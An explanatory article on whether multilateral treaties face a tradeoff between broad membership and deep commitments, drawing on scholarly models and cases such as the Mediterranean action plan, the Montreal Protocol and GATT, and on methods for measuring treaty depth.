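# Breadth versus depth in multilateral agreements

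## What is the tradeoff between breadth and depth?

A multilateral agreement is a commitment among three or more states, usually a treaty. Its breadth is the number of states that are party to it. Its depth is how far it requires them to depart from what they would have done without it, so a treaty that requires only what governments would have done anyway has no depth, however strong its wording. Many scholars and diplomats believe that a treaty can have many members or demanding commitments but not both, so its designers must choose. Governments have faced this question over tariffs, pollution and arms, and would face it again over a binding limit on advanced AI.

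In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), the political scientist Michael Gilligan defined the tradeoff precisely enough to test. It exists if leaving some state out of a treaty would let a remaining member commit to more. This definition compares one treaty under two possible memberships. Finding that large treaties are weaker on average than small ones would not establish a tradeoff, because large treaties may deal with different problems.

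The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, is a common illustration. It had only six founding members, partly because some other West European governments did not want to integrate their economies as much. Gilligan reasons that if those governments had been included, they would presumably have refused a treaty as deep as the Treaty of Rome, and the six would have had to settle for less. This can't be tested, since nobody can rerun the negotiation with more states. The Community is also a special case because its members adopted some policies in common, such as a single tariff on goods from outside. Gilligan argues that the tradeoff exists when all members must set the same policy, but not when each can promise a different amount.

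### How states make a treaty

A second well-known example, the Mediterranean action plan against marine pollution, is less clear-cut than the first, but it also shows the ordinary stages of treaty-making. Governments in the region set up the plan in 1975 under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The plan's legal core is the Barcelona Convention.

Delegations first negotiate the wording of the treaty. Fifteen Mediterranean states sent delegates with full powers to a conference in Barcelona from 2 to 16 February 1976, according to the European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council on the results of the negotiations* (1976). The next stage is adoption, which settles the text but does not bind any state. The glossary of DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, defines adoption as the formal act by which the negotiating parties establish the form and content of the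 treaty. The Barcelona conference adopted the convention and two protocols (further treaties attached to the main one), the first on dumping waste from ships and aircraft and the second on oil spills and similar emergencies.

Governments then sign the treaty. *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) describes signature as closing the bargaining and expressing the negotiating government's consent to the text. The state later accepts the treaty as law by ratifying it, commonly after its parliament has approved. A state that never signed can often accede instead, which has the same legal effect as ratifying, according to the IAEA's *glossary of select depositary terms*. Finally, the treaty enters into force and becomes legally binding on the states that have accepted it, usually once a set number have done so. The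 Barcelona Convention entered into force on 12 February 1978, two years after the conference, but UNEP lists a stricter version of the dumping protocol, which dates from 1995, as still not in force.

A commitment is binding when the state has consented to it through one of these formal acts and the treaty is in force. Breaking it then violates international law, but the violation may go unpunished. No authority above states can make them join or comply, so Gilligan argues that a treaty must give them enough reason to do both.

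Binding commitments can also be shallow. The 1992 UN climate convention is a binding treaty, but Bernauer and colleagues note that its main obligations concern reporting and review. The later Kyoto Protocol set numerical emission targets that a specific group of countries had to reach by a fixed year.

### What went wrong in the Mediterranean

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, gave the Mediterranean plan its bad reputation. They argued that it won consensus by "eliminating any meaningful restrictions on dumping" and by providing no means of enforcing the minimal targets that remained. They called the result an embarrassing failure, with pollution rising and the ecosystem collapsing.

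The charge about dumping is too strong. The 1976 protocol, whose text the treaty portal InforMEA reproduces, bans the dumping of mercury, cadmium, persistent plastics, radioactive waste and crude oil taken on board to be dumped. Dumping arsenic, lead or pesticides requires a special permit each time, and dumping anything else requires a general one. Downs and colleagues' criticism of enforcement is better supported. Each government applies the rules to its own ships and to those loading in its territory, and the protocol sets no penalty for a government that fails to. Their example of fishermen flouting a limit on drift nets does not belong, because that limit was a European Union rule and not part of the plan.

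The plan's gaps were in what its protocols covered and required. Kütting, who studied the plan's environmental effectiveness, points out that the early protocols covered dumping and accidents but left out the oil that tankers routinely discharge, although the plan's designers worried most about oil in the 1970s. A 1980 protocol on pollution from land listed the substances to control but set no emission limits or deadlines.

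That makes the plan shallow, at least in its first two decades. It is a case of the tradeoff only if leaving out some state would have let the others promise more, and neither Downs and colleagues nor Kütting names such a state. Kütting blames officials who aimed at what was administratively feasible, and notes that the oil industry was heavily involved in the talks on offshore drilling. Those pressures could have produced an equally weak text among five states. Downs and colleagues brought up the plan to show what happens without enforcement. Later writers, including Bernauer and colleagues, presented their passage on it as an illustration of the tradeoff between depth and participation.

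The plan's later history also fits the tradeoff poorly, at least on paper. The Barcelona system has grown to 22 parties, which adopted six new or updated regional plans in 2021 and 2023. UNEP says these contain legally binding measures and targets on matters such as waste water and sewage sludge. But IDDRI, a French policy institute, says implementation of the region's agreements is far from systematic, partly because of weak enforcement.

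### Four things that "breadth" can mean

The standard measure of breadth is the number of parties, but people who argue about "broad" treaties often mean something else. They might mean the number of states that took part in the negotiations. Fifteen states took part in Barcelona, or more if one counts the observers, who included the United States, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union.

Breadth might mean the number of states that must agree to the text. Under consensus, a text passes only if no participant formally objects, so the number includes every state taking part in the decision. Under voting, fewer states must agree. For instance, three-quarters of the parties to the 1976 dumping protocol can amend its lists of substances.

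Breadth might also mean the number of eventual parties, which can change for reasons unrelated to enthusiasm for the agreement. The Barcelona Convention went from fifteen states at its founding conference to 22 parties. Three of the additional seven are Albania, Algeria and Syria, which the Commission recorded as absent from the conference's work, and one is the European Union. The other three were added when Yugoslavia broke up and four of its successors replaced it, which increased the number of parties but not the length of coastline covered.

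Coverage, a separate measure, is the share of the regulated activity that the parties account for. The Montreal Protocol restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), industrial chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It came into force in 1989 with only 29 states and the European Community as members, but Gilligan reports that they accounted for 82 percent of world CFC consumption. Conversely, a treaty with a hundred parties can have low coverage if the two states responsible for most of the activity stay out.

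The supposed drawback of breadth comes mainly from states that must agree to the text, because each of them can hold out for weaker terms. Observers have no such power, and neither do states that accede years later to a finished treaty, though those states may gain a say over amendments. The benefit of breadth comes mainly from how much of the relevant activity the treaty covers. Negotiators would avoid much of the tradeoff if they gave few states a veto but still brought most of that activity under the treaty.

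### What outsiders gain, and what leaving them out costs

Suppose the reluctant states do stay out. What happens next depends on whether members can keep the benefits of the treaty to themselves.

Trade agreements can easily exclude outsiders from their benefits, because a government can charge a lower tariff on goods from members than on goods from everybody else. Economists call such benefits excludable. Visa and extradition agreements also provide excludable benefits. Agreements to cut CFCs do not, because, as Gilligan observes, a state cannot emit less towards its treaty partners and more towards other states. When members cut their emissions, the ozone layer recovers over outsiders as well. An outsider that enjoys this recovery without accepting the same limits is free riding.

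Even where the tradeoff is real, a smaller group that agrees to deeper pollution cuts may achieve a smaller total reduction, since the excluded states promise nothing and still benefit from the members' cuts. For example, if ten states each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant and all agree to cut by 10 percent, the total falls by 100 tonnes. If only five join and cut by 30 percent, it falls by 150 tonnes. If only three join and cut by 30 percent, it falls by 90 tonnes, which is less than the shallow treaty among ten would achieve. As long as outsiders do not change their behaviour, the overall percentage reduction is the members' share of emissions multiplied by their average percentage cut.

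### At the founding, or over time

Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021), in *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff*, distinguish two versions of the claim, which can be true or false independently. The static version is that treaties that start with many members require less of them than treaties that start with few. The dynamic version is that an institution becomes less effective at promoting cooperation as it admits more members.

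The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 pact that governed world trade until the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced it in 1995, fits poorly with the static version of the tradeoff but offers some evidence of a tradeoff over time. Bearce and colleagues accept that when the GATT began work in 1948, it was arguably both the deepest and the widest trade regime in existence. But they estimate that the GATT, and later the WTO, raised trade between members most when each had the fewest members, and that the effect became statistically insignificant as more joined. They attribute this to decision-making by consensus, which let any member block new rules and, under the GATT, let a state that had lost a dispute block the ruling against it. However, membership mostly grew over time, so it is hard to separate the effect of size from anything else that weakened the institutions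 over the same decades.

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave a rational-choice explanation of why many organisations start small and expand later. They expected these organisations to end up deeper than those that start large. This is compatible with the dynamic version of the tradeoff, since a club that loses some depth with each admission may still end up deeper than one that started with little.

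### Who believes it

Bernauer and colleagues call the tradeoff the prevailing view in their field, and Bearce and colleagues trace the idea back to work by Kenneth Oye in 1986. Both cite the 1996 article by Downs and colleagues as one of its sources, though that article is more cautious than its reputation. Downs and colleagues suggest that deep regimes may have few members because they keep out states that would often break the rules, but they answer "We do not know" when they ask whether the tradeoff is real.

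Gilligan objects to the tradeoff on logical grounds, based on the point about identical policies. His objection also has some historical support. He found no trace of a "broader versus deeper" debate in the creation of the GATT, and the International Monetary Fund opened in 1946 with 39 members, about 89 percent of the world's market economies, without its founders worrying that less committed members would dilute it. Bernauer and colleagues object that depth has several components, some of which attract members. In their data on more than 200 environmental treaties, those with specific obligations had fewer ratifications, while those that promised assistance had more. Bearce and colleagues concede that such comparisons have given little support to the static version of the tradeoff, and they defend only the dynamic version.

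None of this settles how long an agreement takes to negotiate. Negotiations can easily be quick without producing a deep agreement, or produce a deep one slowly, although people who favour small groups often promise speed and depth together. The Uruguay Round of trade talks ran from 1986 to 1994 and produced the WTO, which started with around a hundred member states and was, on paper, a much deeper institution than the GATT. Mediterranean governments adopted their convention and first two protocols within about a year of launching their plan, but spent nearly ten years on the offshore protocol, which in Kütting's judgement still lacked clearly defined standards. Gilligan noted in 2004 that there was little data on how long states had bargained over their treaties, beyond a few famous cases.

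## How can the depth of a commitment be measured?

To measure depth, researchers have to estimate what governments would have done without the treaty, which nobody can observe. The same treaty can look demanding or trivial depending on which estimate, or counterfactual baseline, they choose.

In their 1996 article, Downs and colleagues first defined depth as how far an agreement captures the benefits that perfect cooperation would bring in its policy area. But it is hard to know what a perfect treaty on tariffs or pollution would achieve, so they instead used how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They admit that, by this measure, even an excellent treaty will look shallow where states have little to gain from cooperating.

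When no trustworthy estimate of the baseline exists, they suggest either assuming that the status quo at signature would have lasted or projecting the trend of the preceding years forward. They call both methods crude.

### One cut, three baselines

Suppose a country emits 100 tonnes of a pollutant a year when it signs a treaty, and the treaty requires it to cut that by 30 percent, to 70 tonnes, in ten years. Suppose also that its emissions had been falling by 2.5 tonnes a year, and that its government had already decided to close an old power station, which would save another 10 tonnes.

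| Baseline | Expected emissions without the treaty | Treaty limit | Cut due to the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo at signature | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Earlier trend, projected forward | 75 | 70 | 5 |
| Trend plus the planned closure | 65 | 70 | 0 |

The promise looks deep compared with the status quo, shallow compared with the trend, and empty once the closure is included. Measuring from the status quo can also understate a commitment's depth. If the country's economy were growing and its emissions were heading for 130 tonnes, the same limit would require a cut of 60 tonnes, twice the cut measured from the status quo.

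All these figures measure de jure depth, the change that a treaty's text requires. De facto depth is the change in behaviour that the treaty produces. If the country would have stayed at 100 tonnes without the treaty and ignored it, the de jure depth would be 30 tonnes and the de facto depth zero.

Both of the 1996 substitutes can fail when applied to arms control. The SALT II treaty of 1979 between the United States and the Soviet Union let the number of nuclear weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent, so it had no depth measured against the status quo. It had little measured against the trend either, since its limits closely matched what the two sides already planned to build. The later START agreement looks much deeper because it cut warheads by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues doubt that it was, because both substitutes rely on the assumption that the Soviet Union would have kept behaving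 as it had during the Cold War, and its political system was by then disappearing. They point out that nobody would measure the depth of NATO by comparing Germany's behaviour during the Second World War with its behaviour afterwards.

### Why compliance is a poor guide

Compliance, meaning that behaviour matches the rule, seems easier to observe than depth, but even a simple compliance rate is hard to calculate. Simmons (1998), in *Compliance with International Agreements*, points out that the denominator is unclear. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, ask, for example, how to weigh Iraq's constant respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Researchers can more easily count how often states obey the rulings of international courts, but Simmons warns that this sample is biased, because governments unwilling to make concessions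 seldom go to court.

A perfect compliance rate can also accompany a useless rule. For most of the history of the international whaling treaties, according to Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, the total quotas roughly matched what the whaling industry wanted to catch. Compliance was nearly perfect on paper, and the whale population crashed. (Evidence emerged later that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch data, so even the compliance may have been partly fictional.)

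Conversely, a rule can change people's behavior even if they constantly break it. Most drivers exceed speed limits, but Raustiala argues that the limits still slow them down. When Montana replaced its numerical daytime limit with a requirement to drive reasonably, the share of motorists driving above 80 miles per hour rose from 2 to 5 percent in the first months. Researchers can rarely make such a clean before-and-after comparison for treaties.

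Downs and colleagues illustrate the problem with a story about school orchestras. A school board member wants to know whether cuts to music funding have done harm. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75 percent less, and fifteen in a district that made no cuts. The orchestras make about equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But she has overlooked the difficulty of the music. Orchestras that rarely rehearse can avoid embarrassment by choosing Haydn over Mahler or Stravinsky.

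States rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect to break, so the treaties researchers can study are mostly ones that their members found manageable. This creates selection bias, because the observable cases differ systematically from the ones researchers want to know about. A high compliance rate may mean that states would keep any commitment they made, or only that they make commitments that are easy to keep.

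### How deep can a promise go?

Downs and colleagues use a model of two trading countries to show why states might prefer easy promises. Without an agreement, each country charges a 100 percent tariff. Both would gain if both cut their tariffs, but each would gain more by keeping its own tariff high while the other cut. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma. A treaty in the model reduces both tariffs by the same percentage. If either country cheats, both return to high tariffs for a fixed number of periods.

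A government that is thinking of cheating weighs the immediate gain, T, against the benefit, B, that the treaty would have given it in each period of the punishment. A punishment of n periods is enough to deter it if

T ≤ B(δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Here δ is the value the government places on a gain in the next period relative to the same gain now. Downs and colleagues set it at 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 percent. The cheater then loses about 1.85 times B from two periods of punishment and 19 times B from permanent punishment.

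Deeper cuts increase the temptation faster than the benefit. In the quadratic version of the model, doubling the cut quadruples T but less than doubles B. Two periods of punishment are enough to sustain a tariff cut of 5 percent. Deeper cuts require longer punishment, and at 37.19 percent only a permanent return to high tariffs is enough. No threat to return to high tariffs can sustain a cut deeper than that, even one that both countries would prefer to no treaty.

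The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions and are not estimates for any real treaty. The model also covers only agreements that members are tempted to break. States that agree on common rules for bank transfers gain nothing by breaking them, so such an agreement could change behaviour a great deal without needing punishment.

If real treaties on tariffs, arms and pollution resemble the model, the deeper ones should have stronger enforcement. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) reports a test of this on fifty environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Thirty-five had no enforcement provisions or mentioned only non-binding arbitration. Five referred vaguely to measures such as "appropriate action", and ten specified a sanction, a fine or enforcement through domestic law. Downs and two colleagues scored every agreement for depth and enforcement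 and found a correlation of 0.74 between the two, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

This strong correlation has more than one explanation. The researchers scored depth by how much members' behaviour had changed since signature, using published accounts of each agreement's impact. States may attach penalties to demanding promises, as the model predicts, or penalties may make states carry out promises they would otherwise neglect. The scores could also include changes that had nothing to do with the agreement, such as the arrival of cheaper technology. Downs calls the depth measure "admittedly crude" and the data no more than a small first step.

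The Uruguay Round provides similar evidence. It substantially reduced trade barriers and made retaliation against violators automatic unless every member objected. Downs thinks the negotiators would not have accepted the new obligations without the new penalties.

### The managerial school

Chayes and Chayes are the best-known members of what Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, which treats broken promises mainly as problems to manage rather than offences to punish. Their article came out three years before the 1996 critique but anticipates several of the points in dispute. It also makes a more modest claim than the critique suggests. Chayes and Chayes say that nobody can verify the general rate of compliance, and they adopt a tendency to comply as a working assumption.

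In their view, states seldom break treaties deliberately. More often, they fall short because the text is ambiguous, they lack the means to carry it out, or the necessary social and economic changes take time. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of CFCs. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not comply without technical help, so threatening them would have achieved little.

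Downs and colleagues answer with violations that look deliberate. They describe the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most violations. It allowed navies to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but two American conversions came closer to 36,000. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent. Ambiguity and a lack of means do not explain these violations well.

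Both sides accept that states shape treaties to suit their interests, and much of their disagreement is about what this implies. Chayes and Chayes find it reassuring, since governments that have spent years working out an acceptable bargain will usually want to keep it. If violations are widespread, they suspect that the bargain was a bad one. To Downs and colleagues, it suggests that states are avoiding promises that would bring larger gains but be harder to keep. They concede that their argument "fizzles" if prisoners' dilemmas are rare among important treaties, and that it is difficult to determine whether they are.

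Chayes and Chayes also defend shallow beginnings. An agreement among many states may have to start with weak obligations because some members lack money or expertise, but the parties can tighten it as they gain experience. A measure of the ozone regime's depth in 1985, for example, would have badly underestimated what it became. The Vienna Convention, adopted that year, required little more than cooperation on research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required a 50 percent cut in CFC consumption, and in 1990 its parties agreed to end consumption completely.

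Critics doubt that the regime caused much of this deepening. Downs notes that by the time of the Montreal talks, the big American producers had developed substitutes for CFCs and had reason to lobby for a treaty. Downs and colleagues add that most of the cuts came before ratification, and they cite economists who concluded that the protocol mainly codified what polluters were already prepared to do. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because companies that expect a ban may make cuts before it becomes law, and those cuts would be an effect of the treaty.

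Both camps cite the rules on oil discharges from tankers as a success. From 1954 to 1978 governments tried to limit how much oil tankers released at sea, but tankers discharged at least three times the legal amount. Governments then required separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect. Managerialists emphasise that inspectors can easily check whether a ship has the right tanks, while Downs and colleagues emphasise that ports could detain a ship without them, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Both probably mattered, since inspection would have little effect without a penalty, and ports could not penalise violations that nobody detected.

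### Testing the Helsinki protocol

The 1985 Helsinki protocol on sulphur emissions is a useful test of the measuring methods because researchers have studied it repeatedly and still disagree. It belongs to the 1979 convention on cross-border air pollution, whose members are mostly European. Twenty-one countries signed the protocol, which required parties to reduce their sulphur emissions, or the amount crossing their borders, by at least 30 percent from 1980 levels by 1993. Cuts that countries had made between 1980 and signing therefore counted toward the target.

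The parties complied fully, but critics objected that the required cuts were too small to do much about the environmental damage. This differs from calling the treaty shallow, because a treaty can change behaviour a great deal and still leave most of the problem unsolved.

The simplest way to measure depth is to code the text. A researcher reads the treaty and records whether it is binding and whether it includes numerical targets, deadlines and penalties. The Helsinki Protocol scores well for its target and deadline. Coding takes little effort, works for hundreds of treaties and is the main option for a new agreement, including any on frontier AI. But because it measures only the wording, it can't distinguish a 30 percent cut that is hard to make from one that would have happened anyway.

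Downs and colleagues note that trade specialists use "depth" to mean how far an agreement reaches into domestic policy, such as social and environmental standards, as well as how far it lowers barriers at the border. Indices of trade-agreement depth are based on coding an agreement's text, typically by counting the subjects it covers, such as services, investment and competition. A long agreement can therefore score higher than a short one that abolishes a single prohibitive tariff, even if the members' laws already meet every clause of the long agreement and the short one may change more.

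Depth can instead be measured by comparing states' behaviour before and after they sign a treaty. The weakness of this method is that it attributes every change since signature to the treaty. The Soviet Union, a party to the Helsinki protocol, broke up two years before the protocol's 1993 deadline, and its industrial output collapsed. Raustiala observes that the collapse brought the former Soviet states into perfect compliance with many environmental treaties they had done nothing to implement.

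A better version compares the outcome with the earlier trend, which avoids crediting a treaty with a decline that was already under way. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* does this for global cigarette consumption, using interrupted time series (a test for a change in the trend at a known date) and forecasts. An unrelated shock around the same time as the treaty can still distort the result. If governments start making cuts during negotiations, the earlier trend also becomes steeper and the treaty looks shallower than it was.

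Researchers can also compare parties with non-parties, but countries choose whether to join. Those that find sulphur cheap to cut, or want to cut it anyway, are more likely to join. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, identify voluntary participation as one of the main obstacles to judging such treaties. They criticise earlier studies, which had concluded that Helsinki reduced emissions, for treating ratification as if it were random.

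Matching is one way to address this problem. The researcher pairs each party with a non-party that resembled it beforehand, for example in income and energy use, and compares how their emissions changed. One such study, using data on fifty countries in the 1979 convention, found no discernible effect from Helsinki, although it did find one from the 1988 Sofia protocol on nitrogen oxides. Matching can account only for measured differences. If the parties' voters cared more about dying forests, and no variable captures this, the study will attribute the effect of their concern to the treaty.

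The synthetic control method replaces the single matched country with a weighted average of several non-parties. The researcher chooses the weights so that the average closely follows the party's emissions in the years before the treaty. If the party's emissions later fall below this average, the gap is the treaty's estimated effect. The method requires a long run of earlier data and enough suitable non-parties. It also assumes that the treaty did not affect the non-parties. If the treaty makes pollution filters cheaper for everyone, non-parties will cut emissions too, and the gap will understate the treaty's effect. An unrelated event that affects only the party, such as a new gas pipeline, can make the gap too large.

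A more recent analysis used global emissions data to estimate what would have happened if countries had not ratified Helsinki, Sofia or a 1991 protocol on volatile organic compounds. It attributed sizeable reductions to the protocols. This contradicts the matching result for Helsinki, and neither method is clearly superior enough to settle the question. Reviewing the regime after 35 years, Byrne (2015), in *The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution*, found that there was still "no definitive approach" to assessing such agreements.

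### Which treaties have had measurable effects?

*International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects* (Hoffman et al., PNAS, 2022) pooled many studies, which reduces the dependence on any one disputed case. According to a later commentary, *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, the study found that treaties often fell short of their intended outcomes except in international trade and finance, and that enforcement was the main feature negotiators could adjust to make treaties in other fields more effective.

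That supports Downs and colleagues, but another finding is closer to the managerial view. The treaties that worked seemed to do so through socialisation and norms, and not only through long-term legal mechanisms. One possible explanation for both findings is that penalties matter partly because governments learn from them which promises the others take seriously.

The poor overall result does not show that most treaties outside trade and finance are empty. A treaty can change behaviour substantially and still miss its goal, and a study can miss a real effect if the data are poor. The effects of trade treaties are easier to measure because governments record trade between each pair of countries and researchers can compare members with non-members. Study design may also affect the results. *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, a published plan for a similar review,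 proposed to check whether the measured effects varied with the rigour of the study and with the number of countries bound by the treaty.

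## Does admitting a reluctant state force everyone to promise less?

Admitting a reluctant state forces everyone to promise less if all members must follow the same policy and the reluctant state gets a vote on it. Those are the key assumptions of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's 1998 model. Gilligan illustrates the model with eleven states that pollute the same body of water. State 1 wants the strictest limit on pollution, state 11 wants the loosest, and the others fall in order between them. The members vote on one limit for everybody.

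Under simple majority voting, the members adopt the limit that the middle member prefers, because a majority would choose it over any alternative. If eleven states, numbered from keenest to most reluctant, all join, they adopt state 6's preferred limit. If only the first five join, they adopt state 3's, which is much stricter. Adding the six reluctant states therefore makes the first five promise less.

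The five-state treaty may still achieve less in total. States 1 and 2 would have polluted less than state 3's limit anyway, so they could now pollute more than before and still comply. Similarly, when the European Community adopted its common tariff on outside goods, some members had to raise their tariffs on frozen chicken, and the United States retaliated in what became known as the Chicken War.

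### Starting small

Downs and colleagues advise founders to begin with the most eager states and admit others as their preferences move closer to the members'. The order matters because their model requires a two-thirds vote to change policy, which protects the policy already in place.

For example, suppose that pollution in the same eleven states is high before the treaty, and that members can change the limit in small steps, each of which needs a two-thirds vote. If all eleven start together, every step needs eight votes, so they stop tightening at state 8's preferred limit. If states 1, 2 and 3 start alone, each step needs only two votes, so they keep tightening until they reach state 2's preferred limit.

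If the three founders admit the other states one at a time, starting with the keenest, the newcomers cannot loosen the limit until there are six members. States 3 to 6 then make up two-thirds of the membership and move the limit to state 3's level. When the ninth member joins, the limit moves to state 4's level, and it stays there even after all eleven states have joined.

Gradual admission reduces the tradeoff but does not remove it. The eleven states end up with state 4's limit rather than state 8's, but the founders had a stricter limit when they were alone. The example also assumes that state 11 will join a treaty far stricter than it wants. In practice, it would probably refuse, which is a reason to wait until its preferences have changed. Until then, the treaty does not include state 11's cuts, and some states may never want to join.

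The evidence for this advice is mixed. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, report that Downs and colleagues attributed the depth of the European Union and some environmental institutions to gradual growth. But Bearce and colleagues estimate that the world trade system's effect on trade weakened as the system grew, even though they note that its entry requirements have tended to become stricter, which should have kept out states that would dilute it.

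Starting with a small group may also change how the remaining states bargain. In *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations*, some participants could make deals among themselves before everyone negotiated together. These early deals did not necessarily improve cooperation, and they widened the gap between what high and low emitters demanded. Low emitters also seemed to cut less when high emitters promised more. The experiment did not model an organisation that votes and admits members over many years, so it is only indirect evidence against the 1998 advice, but it suggests that a keen group's early promises can encourage others to do less.

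### Gilligan's reply

Gilligan thinks the tradeoff in the 1998 model comes from holding every state to the same policy. Suppose two states care a lot about water quality and a third does not. The third wants to keep its own pollution high, but loosening the other two states' limits would make the treaty less attractive to it. The obvious solution is to give the two keen states strict limits and the third a looser one that is still below what it would otherwise emit.

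He turns this into a bargaining model. Each state i has a preferred level for its own pollution, zᵢ, and would like every other state to emit nothing. Its score is

Uᵢ = −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − Σ xⱼ²

where xᵢ is its own pollution and the sum covers the pollution of all the other states. The best possible score is zero. Without a treaty, every state pollutes at its preferred level, although all of them would be better off if they all cut back.

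Bargaining begins when a randomly chosen state proposes a treaty, naming the states it invites and setting a separate limit for each. The treaty takes effect if every invited state accepts. If any refuses, there is no treaty in that round, and the next proposer is also chosen at random. Treaty members punish cheating by returning to their preferred levels for a fixed number of periods.

The proposer wants to give the others as little as possible. It must offer each state enough to make signing at least as good as waiting for the next round, and enough to make complying better than cheating. When willingness to sign is the stricter of these two requirements for every invited state, the limits are

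c₁ = z₁ / (1 + Σλ) for the proposer, and cⱼ = λⱼzⱼ / (1 + Σλ) for each other member

Here λⱼ is a weight that is larger for states that are harder to satisfy, and the sum covers every member except the proposer.

### Five states and a heavy polluter

In Gilligan's main example, four ordinary states each prefer to emit 1 unit and a heavy polluter prefers to emit 2. One of the ordinary states proposes the treaty. Gilligan compares a treaty among all five with one in which the four ordinary states have somehow committed to leaving the heavy polluter out.

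The published pollution levels contain an arithmetic error, although the weights behind them are correct. In the five-state treaty the weights add up to 1.944, so the proposer's limit should be 1 ÷ (1 + 1.944), or 0.34. The published figure of 0.514 is 1 ÷ 1.944, which omits the added 1. The table gives both the published and corrected levels.

| Pollution | No treaty | All five, as published | Four only, as published | All five, corrected | Four only, corrected |
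|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | 1 | 0.514 | 0.465 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| Each other ordinary state | 1 | 0.11 | 0.333 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| Heavy polluter | 2 | 1.34 | 2 | 0.88 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 2.182 | 3.465 | 1.44 | 3.00 |

In both versions, leaving out the heavy polluter increases total pollution, from 2.182 to 3.465 as published and from 1.44 to 3.00 when corrected. Some of the increase comes from the heavy polluter, which goes back to emitting 2 units. But the three ordinary states that did not make the proposal also cut less when the heavy polluter is left out, whereas the tradeoff predicts that they would cut more.

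Ordinary states cut more when the heavy polluter joins because its cut benefits everyone. The treaty is then worth more to them than the minimum they would accept, so they will still sign if the proposer asks for deeper cuts. Each of those cuts also benefits the other members, which lets the proposer ask for a little more.

The proposer is a small exception. Its limit is slightly looser when the heavy polluter joins, because it keeps some of the extra gains. By Gilligan's definition, this still counts as a slight tradeoff between breadth and depth. His general proof covers only the other members, though he notes that any loosening by the proposer is too small to cancel out their cuts.

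The example also shows how unequal tailored terms can be. The heavy polluter gets a lenient limit because it suffers less without a treaty (its score is −4, compared with −7 for each ordinary state). The proposer gets a lenient limit only because it moved first. Real governments might reject a treaty that let one state emit more than four times as much as others in the same position.

### Why would the heavy polluter sign?

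In the model, it signs because refusing would leave everyone without a treaty for another round. Its corrected score is −1.38 inside the five-state treaty, which is much better than −4. But if the other four went ahead without it, its score would be −0.26. (The published figures are −0.739 inside and −0.549 outside, which makes staying out look less tempting than it is.)

Gilligan rules that option out by requiring every invited state to accept. He admits this is a limitation, because real treaties usually enter into force without all the relevant states. If a reluctant state expects the others to go ahead without it, it has a reason to stay out and free ride, and a lenient limit may not persuade it to join.

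His result therefore shows only that other states need not relax their limits to admit a reluctant state that is willing to accept a lighter one. It leaves open whether a reluctant state will accept any limit worth having, and so whether a treaty can be both broad and deep.

The other four states might be able to bring the heavy polluter in by compensating it. With the corrected figures, they gain about 12.5 points in total when it joins, while it loses about 1.1 compared with staying out. If these points could be exchanged like money, the four could cover that loss many times over, but Gilligan's model does not include such payments.

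### Which commitments have to be uniform?

A currency union needs a common monetary policy because there is only one money supply. As Gilligan's argument predicts, European governments worried about breadth and depth when they planned theirs. They discussed letting a "hard core" go first, and they set conditions on budget deficits and inflation that he thinks may have been meant to keep out states with looser policies. A customs union also needs a common external tariff. Technical standards can be similar, since the point is often that everyone uses the same one.

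A total ban sets a limit of zero for every member. If a treaty aims to eliminate biological weapons, letting one reluctant government keep a small stockpile would defeat much of its purpose. But even a ban can set different deadlines for different members. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to meet its limits on CFCs.

Emission targets and tariff schedules can vary more easily. The Kyoto Protocol set different emission targets for different countries, and governments can lower tariffs on different products by different amounts. States can sometimes avoid uniform rules even where they seem necessary. As the European Union grew, its members replaced common rules in some areas with mutual recognition, under which each accepts goods that meet another member's standards. Gilligan suggests that this may have been a way around the tradeoff between breadth and depth.

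Stone and colleagues object that governments rarely use this freedom fully. They say nearly all international agreements set contributions by general rules rather than country by country. Members of the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund pay according to formulas based roughly on economic size. Trade agreements often cut tariffs by a common percentage, and environmental treaties often cut emissions or fishing fleets the same way. They argue that even Kyoto fits this pattern, because negotiators reached its varied targets largely by debating general rules, such as which base year formerly communist countries could use and how much credit to give for forests.

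Part of this disagreement is about what counts as uniform. Gilligan treats the Montreal Protocol as a varied agreement because the United States and Japan could still emit different amounts. Stone and colleagues would count an equal percentage cut, or a ban on producing CFCs, as a uniform policy. An equal percentage cut lets big and small polluters emit different amounts, but it can't give a reluctant state an easier target than a keen one of the same size. Gilligan's model requires limits that can be looser for reluctant states.

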